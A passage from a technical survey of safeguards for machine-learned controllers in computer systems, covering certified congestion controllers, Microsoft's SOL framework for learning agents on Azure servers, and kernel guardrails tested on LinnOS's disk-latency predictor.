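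A fallback held in reserve depends on its trigger and may have to start from a bad state that the model created. Orca's conventional layer, Cubic, needs no trigger because it is already running, so it should carry on if the neural network stops sending adjustments. But Cubic works from whatever window the network has set and cannot reject the network's adjustments, so a series of bad ones takes effect in full. Mao and colleagues' fallback, by contrast, makes every decision in place of the model once it is triggered.

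According to Saxena and colleagues, the arrangement is also too closely tied to congestion control to extend to other models. In Orca, both layers adjust the same number at different speeds. A model that picks one of two disks for a read has no such number to share with a heuristic.

Orca's developers later moved away from the permanent layer. *Computers Can Learn from The Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control* (Yen, Abbasloo and Chao, 2023) presented Sage, a purely data-driven controller that learned from existing conventional ones. *Mutant* (Pappone, Sacco and Esposito, 2025) also drew on existing protocols, but its algorithm learns while running.

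### What C3 certifies

Another line of work kept Orca's two layers and tried to prove something about the neural network. *Canopy* (2024) describes a modified Orca, called C3 in its first version, whose training rewards it for behaviour that a verifier can certify. One property concerns performance and has two parts:

- If recent queueing delays have all been in the top quarter of their range, the window must not grow.
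- If they have all been in the bottom quarter, the window must not shrink.

The other property is robustness. An error of up to 5% in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

To check a property, the verifier passes a range of delays through the neural network instead of a single value. At each layer, it calculates limits guaranteed to contain every possible result. If the final range lies entirely within what the property allows, the property holds for every delay in the starting range. The calculated range is often wider than the true one, so the check can fail even when the controller satisfies the property.

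During training, the verifier gives partial credit. Suppose delays are high and the calculated change in the window lies between −3 and +1 packets. The property allows only changes of zero or less, which cover three quarters of that range, so the verifier's reward is 0.75. In the main experiments, this reward had a weight of 25% and the ordinary performance reward had the other 75%.

Each of these proofs covers only one decision, with every input except the delay fixed at its current value. C3 cannot prove anything about a sequence of decisions because it has no model of how the network responds. It can prove that the window will not grow when delays are high, but not that the delays will come down.

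Most certificates also did not cover every situation. C3 fully satisfied the high-delay rule at 50–66% of time steps and the low-delay rule at 62–71%, each at least 1.8 times as often as Orca. It fully satisfied the robustness rule at 44–70% of time steps, compared with less than 5% for Orca. Ordinary training seems to have made Orca less compliant, since its verifier score fell as its performance reward rose.

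A watchdog that switched to plain Cubic whenever a certificate failed would switch constantly at these rates, and many of the switches would be false trips.

### What the certificates cost

On links with large buffers (queues for waiting data) and highly variable capacity, C3 used 7.5% less bandwidth than Orca. In return, its 95th-percentile delay, which only the slowest 5% of measurements exceed, was 29–78% lower on large-buffer links. With small buffers, C3 had lower delays than Orca and used slightly more bandwidth. Random errors of up to 5% in the measured delay reduced Orca's bandwidth use by as much as 18% and C3's by at most 2%.

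Raising the verifier's share of the reward from 25% to 75% cut delays by a further 42% but lowered bandwidth use by 10.1%. Verification also slowed training from 29.6 rounds per second to 6.2.

In an outside test, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (*CCLab*, 2026) trained an adversary to vary a link's capacity so that controllers would waste bandwidth. In the worst cases, bandwidth use fell by 7 percentage points for Canopy, 12 for Orca and 19 for Cubic, the conventional algorithm. But Cubic had the shortest queueing delays on every set of adversarial traces, and Canopy had the longest. Canopy's delays were also longer than Orca's under ordinary conditions. Canopy's developers had reported the opposite, but the two teams may have tested different versions or settings.

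The right fallback therefore depends on the limit the watchdog enforces. Switching from Orca to Cubic would tend to help if delay was too high, but could make things worse if too much bandwidth was going unused.

### From certified models to certified actions

The EuroSys conference published Canopy in 2026, and SIGOPS reports that the same research programme has applied verification during training to controllers for microservices, the small programs that make up an online service. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) instead checks controllers after training, including Aurora, a learned congestion controller without a Cubic layer. The paper proves that small changes in Aurora's measurements would not reverse its decision to speed up or slow down, as long as each input stayed within 70% of its range, but gives counterexamples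 over the full range.

Aurora's network had nine inputs, so a proof that covers 70% of each input's range covers only roughly 4% of the possible combinations (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). Real measurements are not spread evenly over those combinations, so the proof may cover a much larger share of the ones that occur in practice. A watchdog would still need to detect when an input left the proven range. Saxena and colleagues also expect certified models in general to need monitoring while they run.

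Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, avoid proving anything about the model. It can propose any action, and a filter changes the proposal if necessary before the network equipment carries it out. For each queue, the filter requires

amount removed ≥ current queue + most that could arrive − queue limit

If a queue with a limit of 100 packets holds 80 and up to 50 more could arrive before the next decision, the equipment must remove at least 30 by then. Real equipment may remove fewer packets than the filter requests, so if it reliably removes only three quarters, the filter must request 40. Dropped packets also count as removed, so the filter can keep the queue short by discarding data unless the configuration limits this.

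When no action meets all the requirements, the filter reports this and runs a fallback that breaks them as little as possible, with no firm guarantee. Even a certified action is safe only if the limit on arrivals is correct, the estimate of the current queue is not too low, and the equipment delivers the assumed minimum service. Bilal and colleagues did not formally verify the filter's software. They tested the design in a simulated network with delayed measurements and overload, and left trials on Linux and real hardware for later.

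## SOL: safeguards for learning agents on cloud servers

Bilal and colleagues' filter works only if its measurements are right and it runs on time, but software that manages a busy cloud server can't rely on either. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework that aims to make learning safe under those conditions. The name is short for "Safe On-node Learning". Researchers at Microsoft, Stanford and the University of Texas at Austin designed the framework for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

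A cloud provider rents out virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical server. Each server also runs narrow background management programs called agents, which are unrelated to language models. Azure had 77 of them at the time. They installed updates, created virtual machines, recorded measurements, looked for faults, and divided up processor time, memory and power. Each ran as an ordinary program outside the kernel, under strict resource limits. A watchdog agent might get 1% of the processor and 200 megabytes of memory.

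In 2022, these agents followed fixed heuristics or the results of earlier analysis, and none learned on the server. Wang and colleagues judged that 27 of them, or 35%, could benefit from learning: 18 that monitored the server, 2 that controlled its resources, and 7 watchdogs that might learn to flag serious faults sooner.

Azure already had systems that trained models centrally and answered requests over the network, but they were too slow for an agent that reassigns processor cores every few milliseconds. They would also have needed too much data, since scanning the memory of one 16-gigabyte virtual machine every 300 milliseconds produces 100 megabytes of measurements a minute. An agent that learns on the server avoids both problems, but nobody can fully test its model in advance because the model is trained only as the customer's programs run.

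### The failures SOL plans for

On a platform with millions of servers, some are likely to produce bad input data. A driver may be misconfigured, or a counter may mean something different on a newer processor. A model will often keep learning from such readings without reporting an error.

A model can also be inaccurate even when its data is good. Some workloads change at random, so there is no pattern to learn. Others break an assumption the developer built into the model, such as that the workload is steady or periodic.

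Delayed execution is a separate danger. Agents have lower priority than the customers' virtual machines and the server's own operating system, so a burst of disk or network traffic can stall an agent for an unpredictable time. Even an agent with an accurate model may then act on outdated measurements.

Finally, the agent may harm customers' workloads for reasons that none of its other checks cover. The platform might be moving a virtual machine to another server, or the server might be so short of power that any experiment with its settings does damage. The agent cannot measure the harm from inside a customer's virtual machine, so it has to estimate it from external signals such as processor counters.

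### A Model loop and an Actuator loop

SOL divides every agent into two loops. The Model loop collects data, updates the model and produces predictions. The Actuator loop changes the server's settings. The loops run in separate threads, which the operating system can schedule independently. The Model loop passes its predictions to the Actuator loop through a queue.

A developer writes the functions that each loop needs and a schedule that sets how often to take readings, how many readings make up an epoch (one round of learning), and how long the Actuator may wait for a prediction. SOL then calls the functions on that schedule.

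The Actuator must be able to act without a prediction because a setting stays in effect until something changes it. If an agent raises a processor's speed and the model then stalls, the processor keeps running fast unless the Actuator lowers the speed. SOL therefore calls the Actuator's TakeAction function when a prediction arrives or when the maximum wait ends, whichever comes first. The prediction is an optional input to that function, so the developer has to decide what the agent will do without one.

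Separating the loops also keeps the model's use of processor time from delaying the Actuator. Training can take far more data and arithmetic than changing a setting, so in a single loop it could hold up a simple command to return to normal.

The separation between SOL's two loops is weaker than in a Simplex system whose safe controller runs on different hardware. Both loops run in the same process, so a crash in the model's code can stop the Actuator too. If the operating system delays the whole process, the Actuator is also delayed, and a five-second limit may last longer than that.

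### SmartOverclock's checks on its model

Wang and colleagues built three agents with SOL. One of them, SmartOverclock, decides when to overclock a virtual machine's processor cores, or run them above their normal (nominal) speed. Overclocking helps programs that do a lot of computing, but not while they are waiting for a disk. It also uses much more power and can shorten the hardware's life.

The agent uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that estimates how good each action is in each situation. It reads processor counters every 100 milliseconds to measure how many instructions per second the virtual machine completes. At the end of each one-second epoch, it updates its estimates and picks a speed for the next second. It follows the learned policy 90% of the time and tries a random speed the other 10% to keep learning.

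SOL passes every reading through a function called ValidateData before the model can use it. In SmartOverclock, the number of instructions per second must be between zero and the most the processor could complete at its highest speed. SOL discards readings outside that range. If too few valid readings remain when the epoch's time runs out, SOL skips the update and sends the Actuator a default prediction. A range check can't detect a reading that is wrong but within the range.

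Some bad data will therefore reach the model, so AssessModel periodically tests whether the model is still accurate enough. SmartOverclock's version compares the reward observed while overclocking with the reward expected at the nominal speed. If the average difference over the last 10 epochs falls below a threshold, overclocking is not worthwhile, and SOL stops the model's predictions from reaching the Actuator.

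The model keeps learning while SOL withholds its predictions, and SOL starts using them again if the model passes a later assessment, whereas a circuit breaker must first let through a trial call that may fail. SOL does not remove that risk entirely for SmartOverclock, which still tries random speeds during this period because it cannot measure the benefit of overclocking without doing some.

DefaultPredict uses a heuristic to supply the value that SOL sends in place of the model's prediction. The heuristic should do little harm, even if it is less efficient. For SmartOverclock, the default is the nominal speed. A developer can also send a default prediction partway through an epoch, for example when the model's confidence is low. Doing so ends that epoch and starts a new one.

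Every prediction has an expiry time, including default predictions, since a heuristic may also depend on recent measurements. Before the Actuator acts on a prediction, SOL uses the system clock to check whether it has expired. SmartOverclock's Actuator waits up to 5 seconds, or five epochs, for an unexpired prediction. If none arrives, it sets the cores to the nominal speed. Wang and colleagues considered it acceptable to waste power for a few seconds so that the agent could recover from short delays.

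### SmartOverclock's checks on the result

AssessPerformance ignores the model and measures what the agent is doing to the server. For SmartOverclock, it calculates the share of processor cycles that do useful work:

α = (active cycles − stalled cycles) / total cycles

If a core is active for 700 of 1,000 cycles but spends 600 of those waiting for data, α is 0.1, and running the core faster would mostly add cycles spent waiting. The agent checks the 90th percentile of α over the past 100 seconds. If this is below a threshold, SOL suspends the Actuator loop until the check passes again and calls Mitigate, which returns all cores to the nominal speed.

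Using the 90th percentile makes the safeguard slow to start and quick to end. It trips only when about 90 of the last 100 seconds have been quiet, so a busy program that goes idle could stay overclocked for a minute and a half if no other check intervened. Once the program is busy again, about ten seconds of activity are enough to lift the restriction. The delay in tripping is one reason to check the model directly as well.

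Both of these functions run inside the agent, so they cannot help after it has crashed. The last safeguard, CleanUp, is for that case. SmartOverclock's version kills any running copies of the agent and restores the nominal speed. CleanUp is stateless (it needs no information from the agent), so it works whether the agent is running normally, has crashed or is hanging. It is also idempotent, so calling it twice has the same effect as calling it once.

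Azure's operators can call CleanUp without knowing how the agent works. This is useful because different teams write the agents, and an engineer on duty may never have seen the misbehaving agent's code. Operators can also have automatic signals, such as frequent stalling, trigger CleanUp. Until CleanUp runs, a crashed SmartOverclock would presumably leave the cores at the last speed it set.

### SmartHarvest and SmartMemory

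The second agent, SmartHarvest, predates the SOL framework. Wang's doctoral dissertation, *Improving cloud efficiency with online learning* (2022), presents SmartHarvest first, then SOL as a way to extend online learning to other agents. SmartHarvest lends a low-priority virtual machine the processor cores that customers have rented but are not using. It measures processor use every 50 microseconds and predicts the most cores the customers will need in the next 25 milliseconds. If it predicts too few, their programs have to wait for a core.

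Its ValidateData function discards some accurate readings. When customers are using all the cores they have, the agent cannot determine whether they would have used more. If the model learned from these readings, it would underestimate demand.

SmartHarvest can tolerate much less delay than SmartOverclock, so its Actuator returns every borrowed core if no prediction arrives within 100 milliseconds. AssessModel measures how often the model's predictions leave the customers with no idle cores. AssessPerformance measures how long the customers' virtual processors wait for a physical one. If the longest 1% of those waits are too long, Mitigate stops the lending.

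SmartMemory manages servers that have a small amount of fast memory and a larger amount of slow, cheap memory. It tries to keep the most heavily used data in the fast memory. To find this data, it scans and clears markers that show whether a program has used each page (4 kilobytes of memory). Each clearing slows the program a little, so the agent learns how often to scan each 2-megabyte region, from every 300 milliseconds to every 9.6 seconds.

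The agent tests its accuracy by scanning a random 10% of regions at the fastest rate and treating the result as the truth. If the model's chosen rates would have missed more than 25% of the accesses, SOL switches to a cautious default that lets only the least-used 5% of regions move to slow memory. A late prediction requires no immediate action because the data can stay where it is. If more than 20% of accesses go to slow memory, Mitigate moves the 100 busiest regions back.

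SmartMemory's CleanUp function cannot always return the server to its original state. It moves data back to fast memory until everything has returned or the fast memory is full, and other programs may have taken the space in the meantime. SmartOverclock does not have this problem because returning a processor to its nominal speed needs no spare resource.

### What happened when the researchers injected faults

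Wang and colleagues tested the agents on one server with 52 cores. For SmartOverclock, they defined the nominal speed as 1.5 gigahertz and let the agent choose among 1.5, 1.9 and 2.3 gigahertz. The processor could run at up to 2.6 gigahertz, so the tests imitated overclocking without exceeding the hardware's ordinary range.

When nothing was broken, SmartOverclock adapted to three workloads. On a synthetic workload that alternated between heavy computing and idleness, keeping the processor at 2.3 gigahertz all the time was only 13% faster than letting the agent set the speed, and it used twice as much power. For a disk-bound program, the agent mostly kept the processor at its nominal speed, apart from random trials.

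The researchers then caused failures on purpose and compared the agents with and without the relevant safeguard:

| Agent | Fault or difficult condition | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock | 5% of readings out of range | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| SmartOverclock | Model always picks the highest speed | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| SmartOverclock | Model stalls for 30 seconds as work ends | 36% more power | 3% more power |
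| SmartHarvest | Model learns from periods when all cores are busy | Slowest responses up to 40% longer | Well under 10% longer |
| SmartHarvest | One-second delays as demand rises | Slowest responses up to 30% longer | Effect up to three times smaller |
| SmartMemory | Program repeatedly starts and stops | Meets its target 66% of the time | Meets its target 90% of the time |

The disk-bound program showed the largest difference. A model that always chose the highest speed increased power use by 268% compared with a working model, with no benefit to the program. AssessModel detected that overclocking brought no reward and limited the increase to 18%. The same broken model did little harm with a key-value store, a kind of database, that always benefited from overclocking. But Wang and colleagues point out that such a program could change its behaviour at any moment and the model would not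 respond.

The test's 30-second stall began just as the synthetic workload finished a batch. A version of the agent that waited for the model kept an idle processor overclocked for the whole 30 seconds, while SOL's Actuator stopped waiting after 5 seconds.

SmartMemory's results show why an agent needs checks on both the model and the outcome. The test program repeatedly ran a benchmark for 150 seconds and then slept for 80, so its memory use kept changing. The outcome check corrected isolated problems at once. But about 800 seconds into the run, the model became inaccurate for several epochs in a row, and the outcome check alone took several minutes to bring slow-memory accesses back under the limit. With the model check also switched on, SOL rejected the bad predictions, and slow-memory accesses stayed under the limit throughout that period.

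These results are good, but the researchers chose faults that suited the checks. The bad readings were out of range, which is what ValidateData checks for, and a model stuck at the highest speed is easier to recognise than one that is slightly wrong most of the time. The researchers also tested one kind of fault at a time, although the paper's stated aim was to handle problems in the workload, the model and the server together. The 30-second stall delayed only the Model thread. The researchers did not test a crashed agent or a call to CleanUp, and they did not report a rate of false trips.

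### Azure after SOL

Wang and colleagues report no deployment of SOL, and Microsoft does not appear to have announced one since. Two later systems for Azure did similar work. The paper on each shares an author with the SOL paper but does not mention SOL.

In *SmartOClock*, Stojkovic, Misra and colleagues (2024) returned to overclocking and argued that guessing a program's needs from processor counters works badly when the platform can't see inside the virtual machine. In their measurements, some services met their response-time targets on a busy processor while others missed them on a fairly idle one. SmartOClock therefore lets the customer's software signal when it needs more speed. It uses less learning than SmartOverclock. For example, it forecasts a server's power use at 9 a.m. on a weekday by taking the median of the 9 a.m. readings from the previous week's five weekdays.

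SmartOClock came closer to production than SOL. Microsoft ran real services with overclocking on a cluster of 56 servers, which it built in two racks of an Azure data centre. At one service's peak of 1,800 requests per second, overclocking reduced processor utilisation by 23%. The deployment did not yet include the part of SmartOClock that coordinates servers across the cluster.

*Coach* (Reidys, Zardoshti and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that does learn on the server. Coach lets Azure promise customers more memory and processor time than a server has, assuming they will not all need it at once. A moving average predicts demand for the next 20 seconds, and a small neural network predicts it for the next 5 minutes. The network trains for 24 hours before the agent uses its predictions.

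As in SOL, the safeguard does not depend on the model being right. A separate monitor checks for actual memory shortages every 20 seconds and triggers a remedy if it finds one the predictors missed. The agent can free memory that programs have not used recently, add spare memory to the shared pool, or, as a last resort, move a virtual machine to another server. In one test, a memory shortage slowed a program by a factor of up to 4.3, and acting on predictions reduced that to 1.3.

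Reidys and colleagues tested Coach on one production server and in simulation, because full deployment "takes multiple years". Earlier versions used more complex algorithms, which the team replaced with methods that operators could follow when something went wrong, such as dividing the day into four-hour blocks. They considered more sophisticated learning impractical because it offered only marginal gains and its decisions were harder to interpret.

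### Checks that belong to one agent

One of Saxena and colleagues' two objections to SOL is that its checks and remedies are tied to a single agent. They note that several learned components may affect the same goal, such as fair scheduling or fast access to memory, and SOL gives developers no way to state a limit for the system as a whole. Suppose two agents are each allowed to slow a customer's program by up to 10%. If both stay just within their limits, the program could run about 21% slower while every check passes.

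Research on SmartOClock shows what a single agent's checks can miss. Wang and colleagues tested SOL on one server because, they wrote, agents on different servers are independent. But overclocking agents are not fully independent, because the servers in a rack share a power limit. When their combined power use exceeds it, the rack slows them all down, including those not overclocked. Stojkovic and colleagues simulated clusters already close to their limits and compared each system with an ideal one that knew every server's power use. A system that granted every overclocking request caused 118.6 times as many of these slowdowns as the ideal one. SmartOClock, which gives each server its own share of the rack's power, caused 6.3 times as many.

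SmartOverclock's published checks also do not limit the total time that each core spends overclocked, so a program that always benefited from a higher speed would pass all of them while it wore out the processor. A chip manufacturer's model suggested that a processor overclocked half the time would age by five years in less than one. SmartOClock does limit each core's total overclocked time.

SmartOverclock's fallback has a similar weakness. Returning to the nominal speed is safe for customers who treat overclocking as a bonus, but those who rent fewer virtual machines because overclocking handles their busy periods will miss response-time targets. SmartOClock predicts when the permitted overclocking will run out and starts extra virtual machines beforehand. When Stojkovic and colleagues cut the overclocking allowance to between 75% and 25% of its original size, a version that reacted only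 after the allowance ran out missed its targets 5.0–7.2% of the time, while the version that planned ahead never missed them.

Saxena and colleagues also object that SOL leaves too much work to developers, who must write every assessment function themselves. Wang and colleagues had accepted this extra work, arguing that effort put into safeguards in advance saves more effort once the agent is in production. The added code is modest. SmartHarvest grew from 1,900 to 1,990 lines when they rebuilt it in SOL with the full set of checks.

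Deciding what to check is harder than writing the code. Wang and colleagues set most of the parameters by experiment, and a threshold that works for one server and a few test programs may not work for millions of customers. SOL requires an AssessPerformance function but cannot check its quality, so a function that always reported acceptable performance would satisfy the framework. Saxena and colleagues propose a framework of kernel guardrails that lets developers state a limit separately from the model it restrains and automatically generates the monitoring code.

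## LinnOS and guardrails for learned kernel policies

Saxena and colleagues tested their guardrails on LinnOS, a modified Linux for storage systems that keep copies of the same data on several flash disks (Hao, Toksoz and colleagues, 2020, *LinnOS*). Before each urgent read, a small neural network in the kernel predicts whether the disk will respond quickly. If it predicts a slow response, the program can read another copy instead.

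### Predicting a slow read

A flash disk moves data around to free up space, empties its write buffer and spreads wear across its chips. The kernel cannot observe this work, but a read that arrives during it has to wait. Hao and colleagues found that such delays can affect 1% to 25% of reads.

The usual remedy for slow reads is hedging. Once a read has taken longer than, say, 95% of reads normally do, the program sends a duplicate to another disk, but by then it has already lost time waiting.

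When a program marks a read as urgent, LinnOS uses a neural network to classify it as fast or slow before the wait begins. If the prediction is "fast", the kernel sends the read to the disk. If it is "slow", the kernel revokes the read and returns an error code, and the program tries the next copy. The program does not mark its attempt at the last copy as urgent, so that attempt bypasses the model and the read always completes.

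The network's inputs are the amount of work waiting at the disk, the time each of the last four completed requests took, and the amount of work that was waiting when each of those requests arrived. If recent requests were slow even though little work was waiting, the disk is probably busy with housekeeping. The network has 8,706 parameters, occupies 68 kilobytes of kernel memory and takes 4 to 6 microseconds per decision. Hao and colleagues also tried a much larger network, which was 8–12 percentage points more accurate on some workloads, but it added 1,670 microseconds to each decision, far too long when many reads finish in a few hundred.

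The boundary between fast and slow differs from disk to disk. LinnOS simulates a range of boundaries for each combination of disk and workload and picks the one that would save the most time. In the tests, the chosen boundary varied from the 72nd to the 98th percentile of read times.

### LinnOS's own protection against mistakes

The model can make two kinds of mistake. In a false submit, it predicts a fast read but the disk is slow. In a false revoke, it predicts a slow read from a disk that would have been fast.

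Hao and colleagues considered false submits much more serious than false revokes, because the kernel cannot withdraw a read once the disk has it. In their tests, rerouting a read after a false revoke took only 15 microseconds, and the next disk is usually free. If three disks are each busy 5% of the time, independently, all three are busy at once only 0.0125% of the time.

LinnOS therefore trains its model with an extra penalty for false submits. Across the test workloads, the false-submit rate fell from 1.3–10.8% to 0.7–5.7%, while the false-revoke rate rose to 2.8–9.7%. LinnOS can also sample the workload every few hours and retrain the model if the boundary between fast and slow has moved by five percentiles.

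Hedging handles the remaining false submits. LinnOS uses the false-submit rate measured during training to set how long the program waits before sending a duplicate read. If the rate is 6%, the program sends the duplicate once a read has taken longer than 94% of reads do. It waits for the usual 95th percentile if the rate is 5% or less.

With this hedging, LinnOS had average read times 9.6–79.6% lower than hedging alone. Without it, LinnOS still had lower averages than hedging alone, but its slowest 1% of reads became much slower.

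LinnOS still relies on the model's predictions under all of these measures. If the workload changes between two recalibrations, LinnOS keeps using an outdated boundary. Hao and colleagues give the example of a model trained to treat anything under 5 milliseconds as fast. If the right boundary drops to 3 milliseconds, LinnOS will keep accepting reads that take 4 milliseconds, although another disk could have answered sooner. A check that runs every second could detect this hours earlier.

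### Six properties to check

Each guardrail that Saxena and colleagues propose has a property that should hold and at least one action for the kernel to take when it does not. They describe six kinds of property:

| What the kernel examines | Property | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Inputs resemble the training data | The range and quartiles of the inputs have not shifted |
| Output | Similar inputs produce similar outputs | Noise in a network measurement does not swing the sending rate |
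| Output | Outputs are legal | A model does not allocate more memory than is available |
| System behaviour | Decisions are good enough | A learned cache gets more hits than one that evicts data at random |
| System behaviour | The model is worth its overhead | Running the model takes less time than its decisions save |
| System behaviour | The system stays fair and keeps working | No task waits too long for a processor |

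The checks on system behaviour would work equally well on a hand-written heuristic, since they do not depend on how the policy reached its decisions.

Some of these properties are much easier to check than others. Checking whether an output is legal may take one comparison. In their conference talk, Saxena and colleagues suggested testing robustness by running the model twice for every decision, the second time on a slightly altered input. For LinnOS, that would roughly double the 4 to 6 microseconds each decision takes.

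Decision quality is harder still to check, because it depends on how well the alternative would have done. A cache can simulate random eviction alongside its actual policy and compare hit rates. But when a read goes to one disk, the kernel can't measure how long another disk would have taken unless it sends a duplicate read there.

### Four actions

The simplest action is to report the violation by logging the inputs and the system's state. Logging does not correct the problem, so Saxena and colleagues recommend it for early warnings, such as a gradual drift in the inputs. The second action is the fallback, which replaces the model with a known-safe policy.

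The third action is to retrain the model on newer data. Training happens away from the kernel and takes time, so the old model may keep making bad decisions unless the guardrail also replaces it, which is possible because the language allows several actions for one property. Retraining also needs protection from abuse, since a hostile program could cause violations to make the system retrain repeatedly.

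The fourth action, deprioritise, changes the workload rather than the policy. The kernel lowers the priority of some tasks or kills them to free resources, much as Linux kills a program when memory runs out. Saxena and colleagues call this drastic and would use it mainly where there is no existing policy to fall back on.

In the talk, they applied all four to LinnOS. The kernel could log a wrong prediction, replace the model with a hedging heuristic, or retrain the model. It could also lower the priority of kswapd, a background task that frees memory, so that kswapd sends fewer disk requests.

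### When to check and where to keep the measurements

A developer writes each guardrail in a small specification language made up of triggers, rules and actions. The trigger determines when the kernel checks a condition, and the rule contains that condition, so "trigger" has a narrower meaning here than it does for a circuit breaker.

The two kinds of trigger are TIMER, which runs the check at fixed intervals, and FUNCTION, which runs it whenever the kernel calls a particular function, such as a learned scheduler's decision routine. The rule is separate from the trigger, so a developer can trade overhead against delay by changing how often the kernel checks.

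Many rules depend on measurements from several parts of the kernel. For example, a developer may want the average page fault latency to stay below 2 milliseconds over every ten seconds, but page faults occur in several places. The framework therefore has a shared store, where any part of the kernel can record a value under a name with SAVE and any guardrail can read it with LOAD.

The framework is meant to compile each guardrail automatically into a monitor that runs in the kernel, either as a BPF program or as a kernel module, which is ordinary kernel code that Linux loads while running. The verifier would check only the BPF version. Saxena and colleagues argue that allowing just a few kinds of action makes it easier to show that a monitor is correct and will not crash. But their talk listed smooth compilation among the open research problems, and they published no measurements of a monitor's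 overhead.

Developers still have to choose the limits. Some can come from the score the model was trained to maximise, while others, such as a reasonable standard of fairness, depend on the machine and its users. Saxena and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them automatically as the system runs. However, limits tightened during a quiet week might trigger the guardrails on an ordinary busy day, when nothing is wrong.

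### The published example, line by line

The paper's one complete guardrail, named "low-false-submit", has a single line for each part:

- **Trigger:** `TIMER(start_time, 1e9)`. The kernel checks the rule every billion nanoseconds, which is once a second. The line gives no stop time, so the checks presumably continue indefinitely.
- **Rule:** `LOAD(false_submit_rate) <= 0.05`. The kernel reads the latest false-submit rate from the shared store. The rule holds if the rate is 5% or less.
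- **Action:** `SAVE(ml_enabled, false)`. If the rate is above 5%, the kernel records in the store that the model is off.

The action is not one of the four in the paper's grammar, which has no way to write a value to the store. The talk's version of the grammar adds a general expression as a fifth option, which would cover this action.

These three lines do not stop the neural network directly. The talk included the code that must be added to LinnOS, which checks `ml_enabled` before LinnOS uses a prediction, and calculates and saves the false-submit rate. The guardrail therefore relies on LinnOS both to supply the rate and to stop using the network. If the code that updates the rate stalled, the store would keep the last value and the check would continue to pass. A second rule could limit the age of the stored value, much as SOL gives every prediction an expiry time.

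The listing also has no rule that turns the model back on by setting `ml_enabled` to true, although Saxena and colleagues write that a guardrail can disable a learned policy "temporarily". Reversing the existing rule would not work, because the model submits no reads once it is off. The recorded rate would either stay at its last value or drop to zero, depending on how LinnOS calculates it, and neither value would show whether the model had improved.

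One solution would be for the model to keep making predictions, which the kernel would record but not act on. Every read would then go to its original disk, so the kernel could count false revokes as well as false submits. Hao and colleagues could not count false revokes in their live tests because a revoked read never reaches its original disk. The predictions would still use processor time, but the kernel could make them after sending each read so that no program had to wait for them.

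### One latency plot

The only experimental result for the guardrail is a plot of the moving average of disk latency for LinnOS with and without the guardrail. Partway through, the false-submit rate exceeds the limit and the kernel turns the model off. From then on, the average is lower with the guardrail than without it.

The time axis has no units, so readers cannot tell from the plot how long the model did harm before the switch or how long the improvement lasted. Saxena and colleagues do not describe the workload or the disks, and they report no repeat runs. The result shows that the switch can help in at least one case, but not how often the guardrail would trip unnecessarily or miss a model that was doing harm.

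There are reasons to expect false trips. LinnOS had a false-submit rate of 5.7% on its worst workload after the biased training, so this guardrail might turn off a model that was working as well as its designers expected, though the two papers may calculate the rate differently. The guardrail might also trip by chance on a quiet disk. One of Hao and colleagues' test workloads averaged about 36 reads a second, and two false submits among 36 reads would exceed 5%.

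Such a trip could slow reads considerably, because the example falls back to Linux's default behaviour. In Hao and colleagues' tests, average read times without any protection were 1.3 to 6.5 times those of LinnOS with hedging. The hedging heuristic that Saxena and colleagues mentioned in their talk would probably be a better fallback for most workloads.

### What the false-submit rate leaves out

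A false submit means the model missed a chance to avoid a slow disk. Default Linux would have sent the read to the same disk, so a false submit on the first disk delays the program only by the few microseconds spent on the prediction. The model generally does worse than the default only when it redirects reads unnecessarily, for example from a free disk to a busy one. A guardrail that counts only false submits does not measure those redirects.

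This makes the plot harder to interpret. Turning off the model reduced latency, so the model must have been adding latency, but Saxena and colleagues do not identify how. The cause may have been needless detours or the extra load they put on the other disks.

Heimdall, a later neural network that chooses between two disks in much the same way as LinnOS, makes mostly this kind of mistake. Bogdan (2026), in *Predicting, Fast and Slow*, trained it on the first minute of each of 57 recorded workloads and scored its predictions over the next two minutes. Every read in this test actually went to the disk, so Bogdan could measure both kinds of mistake. In the median workload, Heimdall classified 52% of reads as slow when only 30% were. False revokes made up a median of 73% of its mistakes.

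Bogdan traces the bias to Heimdall's training data, which labels whole stretches of time as slow, including the fast reads within them. A false-submit limit would miss most of the resulting errors.

Checking the inputs would not have helped much either. A model with a consistent bias can be wrong about familiar inputs. Bogdan tried nine methods of estimating when a prediction is unreliable, including some that measure how far an input is from the training data, which is close to the first of the six guardrail properties. Bogdan then measured how often each method ranked a wrong prediction as less reliable than a right one. The methods' median scores ranged from 46% to 52%, while random guessing would score 50%.

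A simple record of the disk's recent behaviour did better. Bogdan's table has 4,096 entries, one for each combination of read size, amount of data outstanding, age of the oldest unfinished request, and whether the disk has just been quiet. Each entry estimates how often such reads are slow, as a number between 0 and 1. When a read finishes, its entry moves 1/64 of the way towards 1 if the read was slow, or towards 0 if it was fast. Looking up an entry takes 21 nanoseconds.

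The table's median score for detecting wrong predictions was 68%. It also predicted slow reads better than Heimdall did, so a table like this might serve as both the check and the fallback. But its advantage came mostly from exposing Heimdall's bias, and was not clear with two other learned controllers that Bogdan tried. The 57 workloads ran on only one model of disk.

Bogdan's results also raise doubts about using latency to judge a monitor, because a monitor can be poor at finding a model's mistakes without this showing in the latency figures. In a separate test on two enterprise disks with hedging on, Bogdan compared ways of choosing which predictions to distrust. The choice made little difference to the latency of the slowest 0.1% of reads. Even a method that was told which predictions had been wrong in an earlier run improved that latency by at most 13%.

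### Guardrails that set one another off

Saxena and colleagues warn that several guardrails in one kernel can create a feedback loop, in which correcting one violation causes another and the system alternates between the two.

Suppose one guardrail turns LinnOS off when its predictions use more than 1% of the processor, and another turns it on when more than 5% of reads are slow. LinnOS used 0.3–0.7% of the processor for each disk in Hao and colleagues' tests, so a machine with three busy disks could exceed the first limit. The first guardrail would then turn the model off, slow reads would rise above 5%, and the second guardrail would turn it back on, pushing processor use above 1% again.

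Each guardrail is reasonable on its own, but its remedy directly violates the other. A wide safety margin before switching back, as in the pendulum experiment, would therefore not end this cycle. The developer would have to decide which limit matters more or find a fallback that satisfies both.

If two guardrails write to `ml_enabled` in the shared store, the last write takes effect, so a guardrail that monitors latency could restart a model that another had stopped for making bad predictions. Giving each guardrail its own switch, and running the model only when every switch is on, would prevent this.

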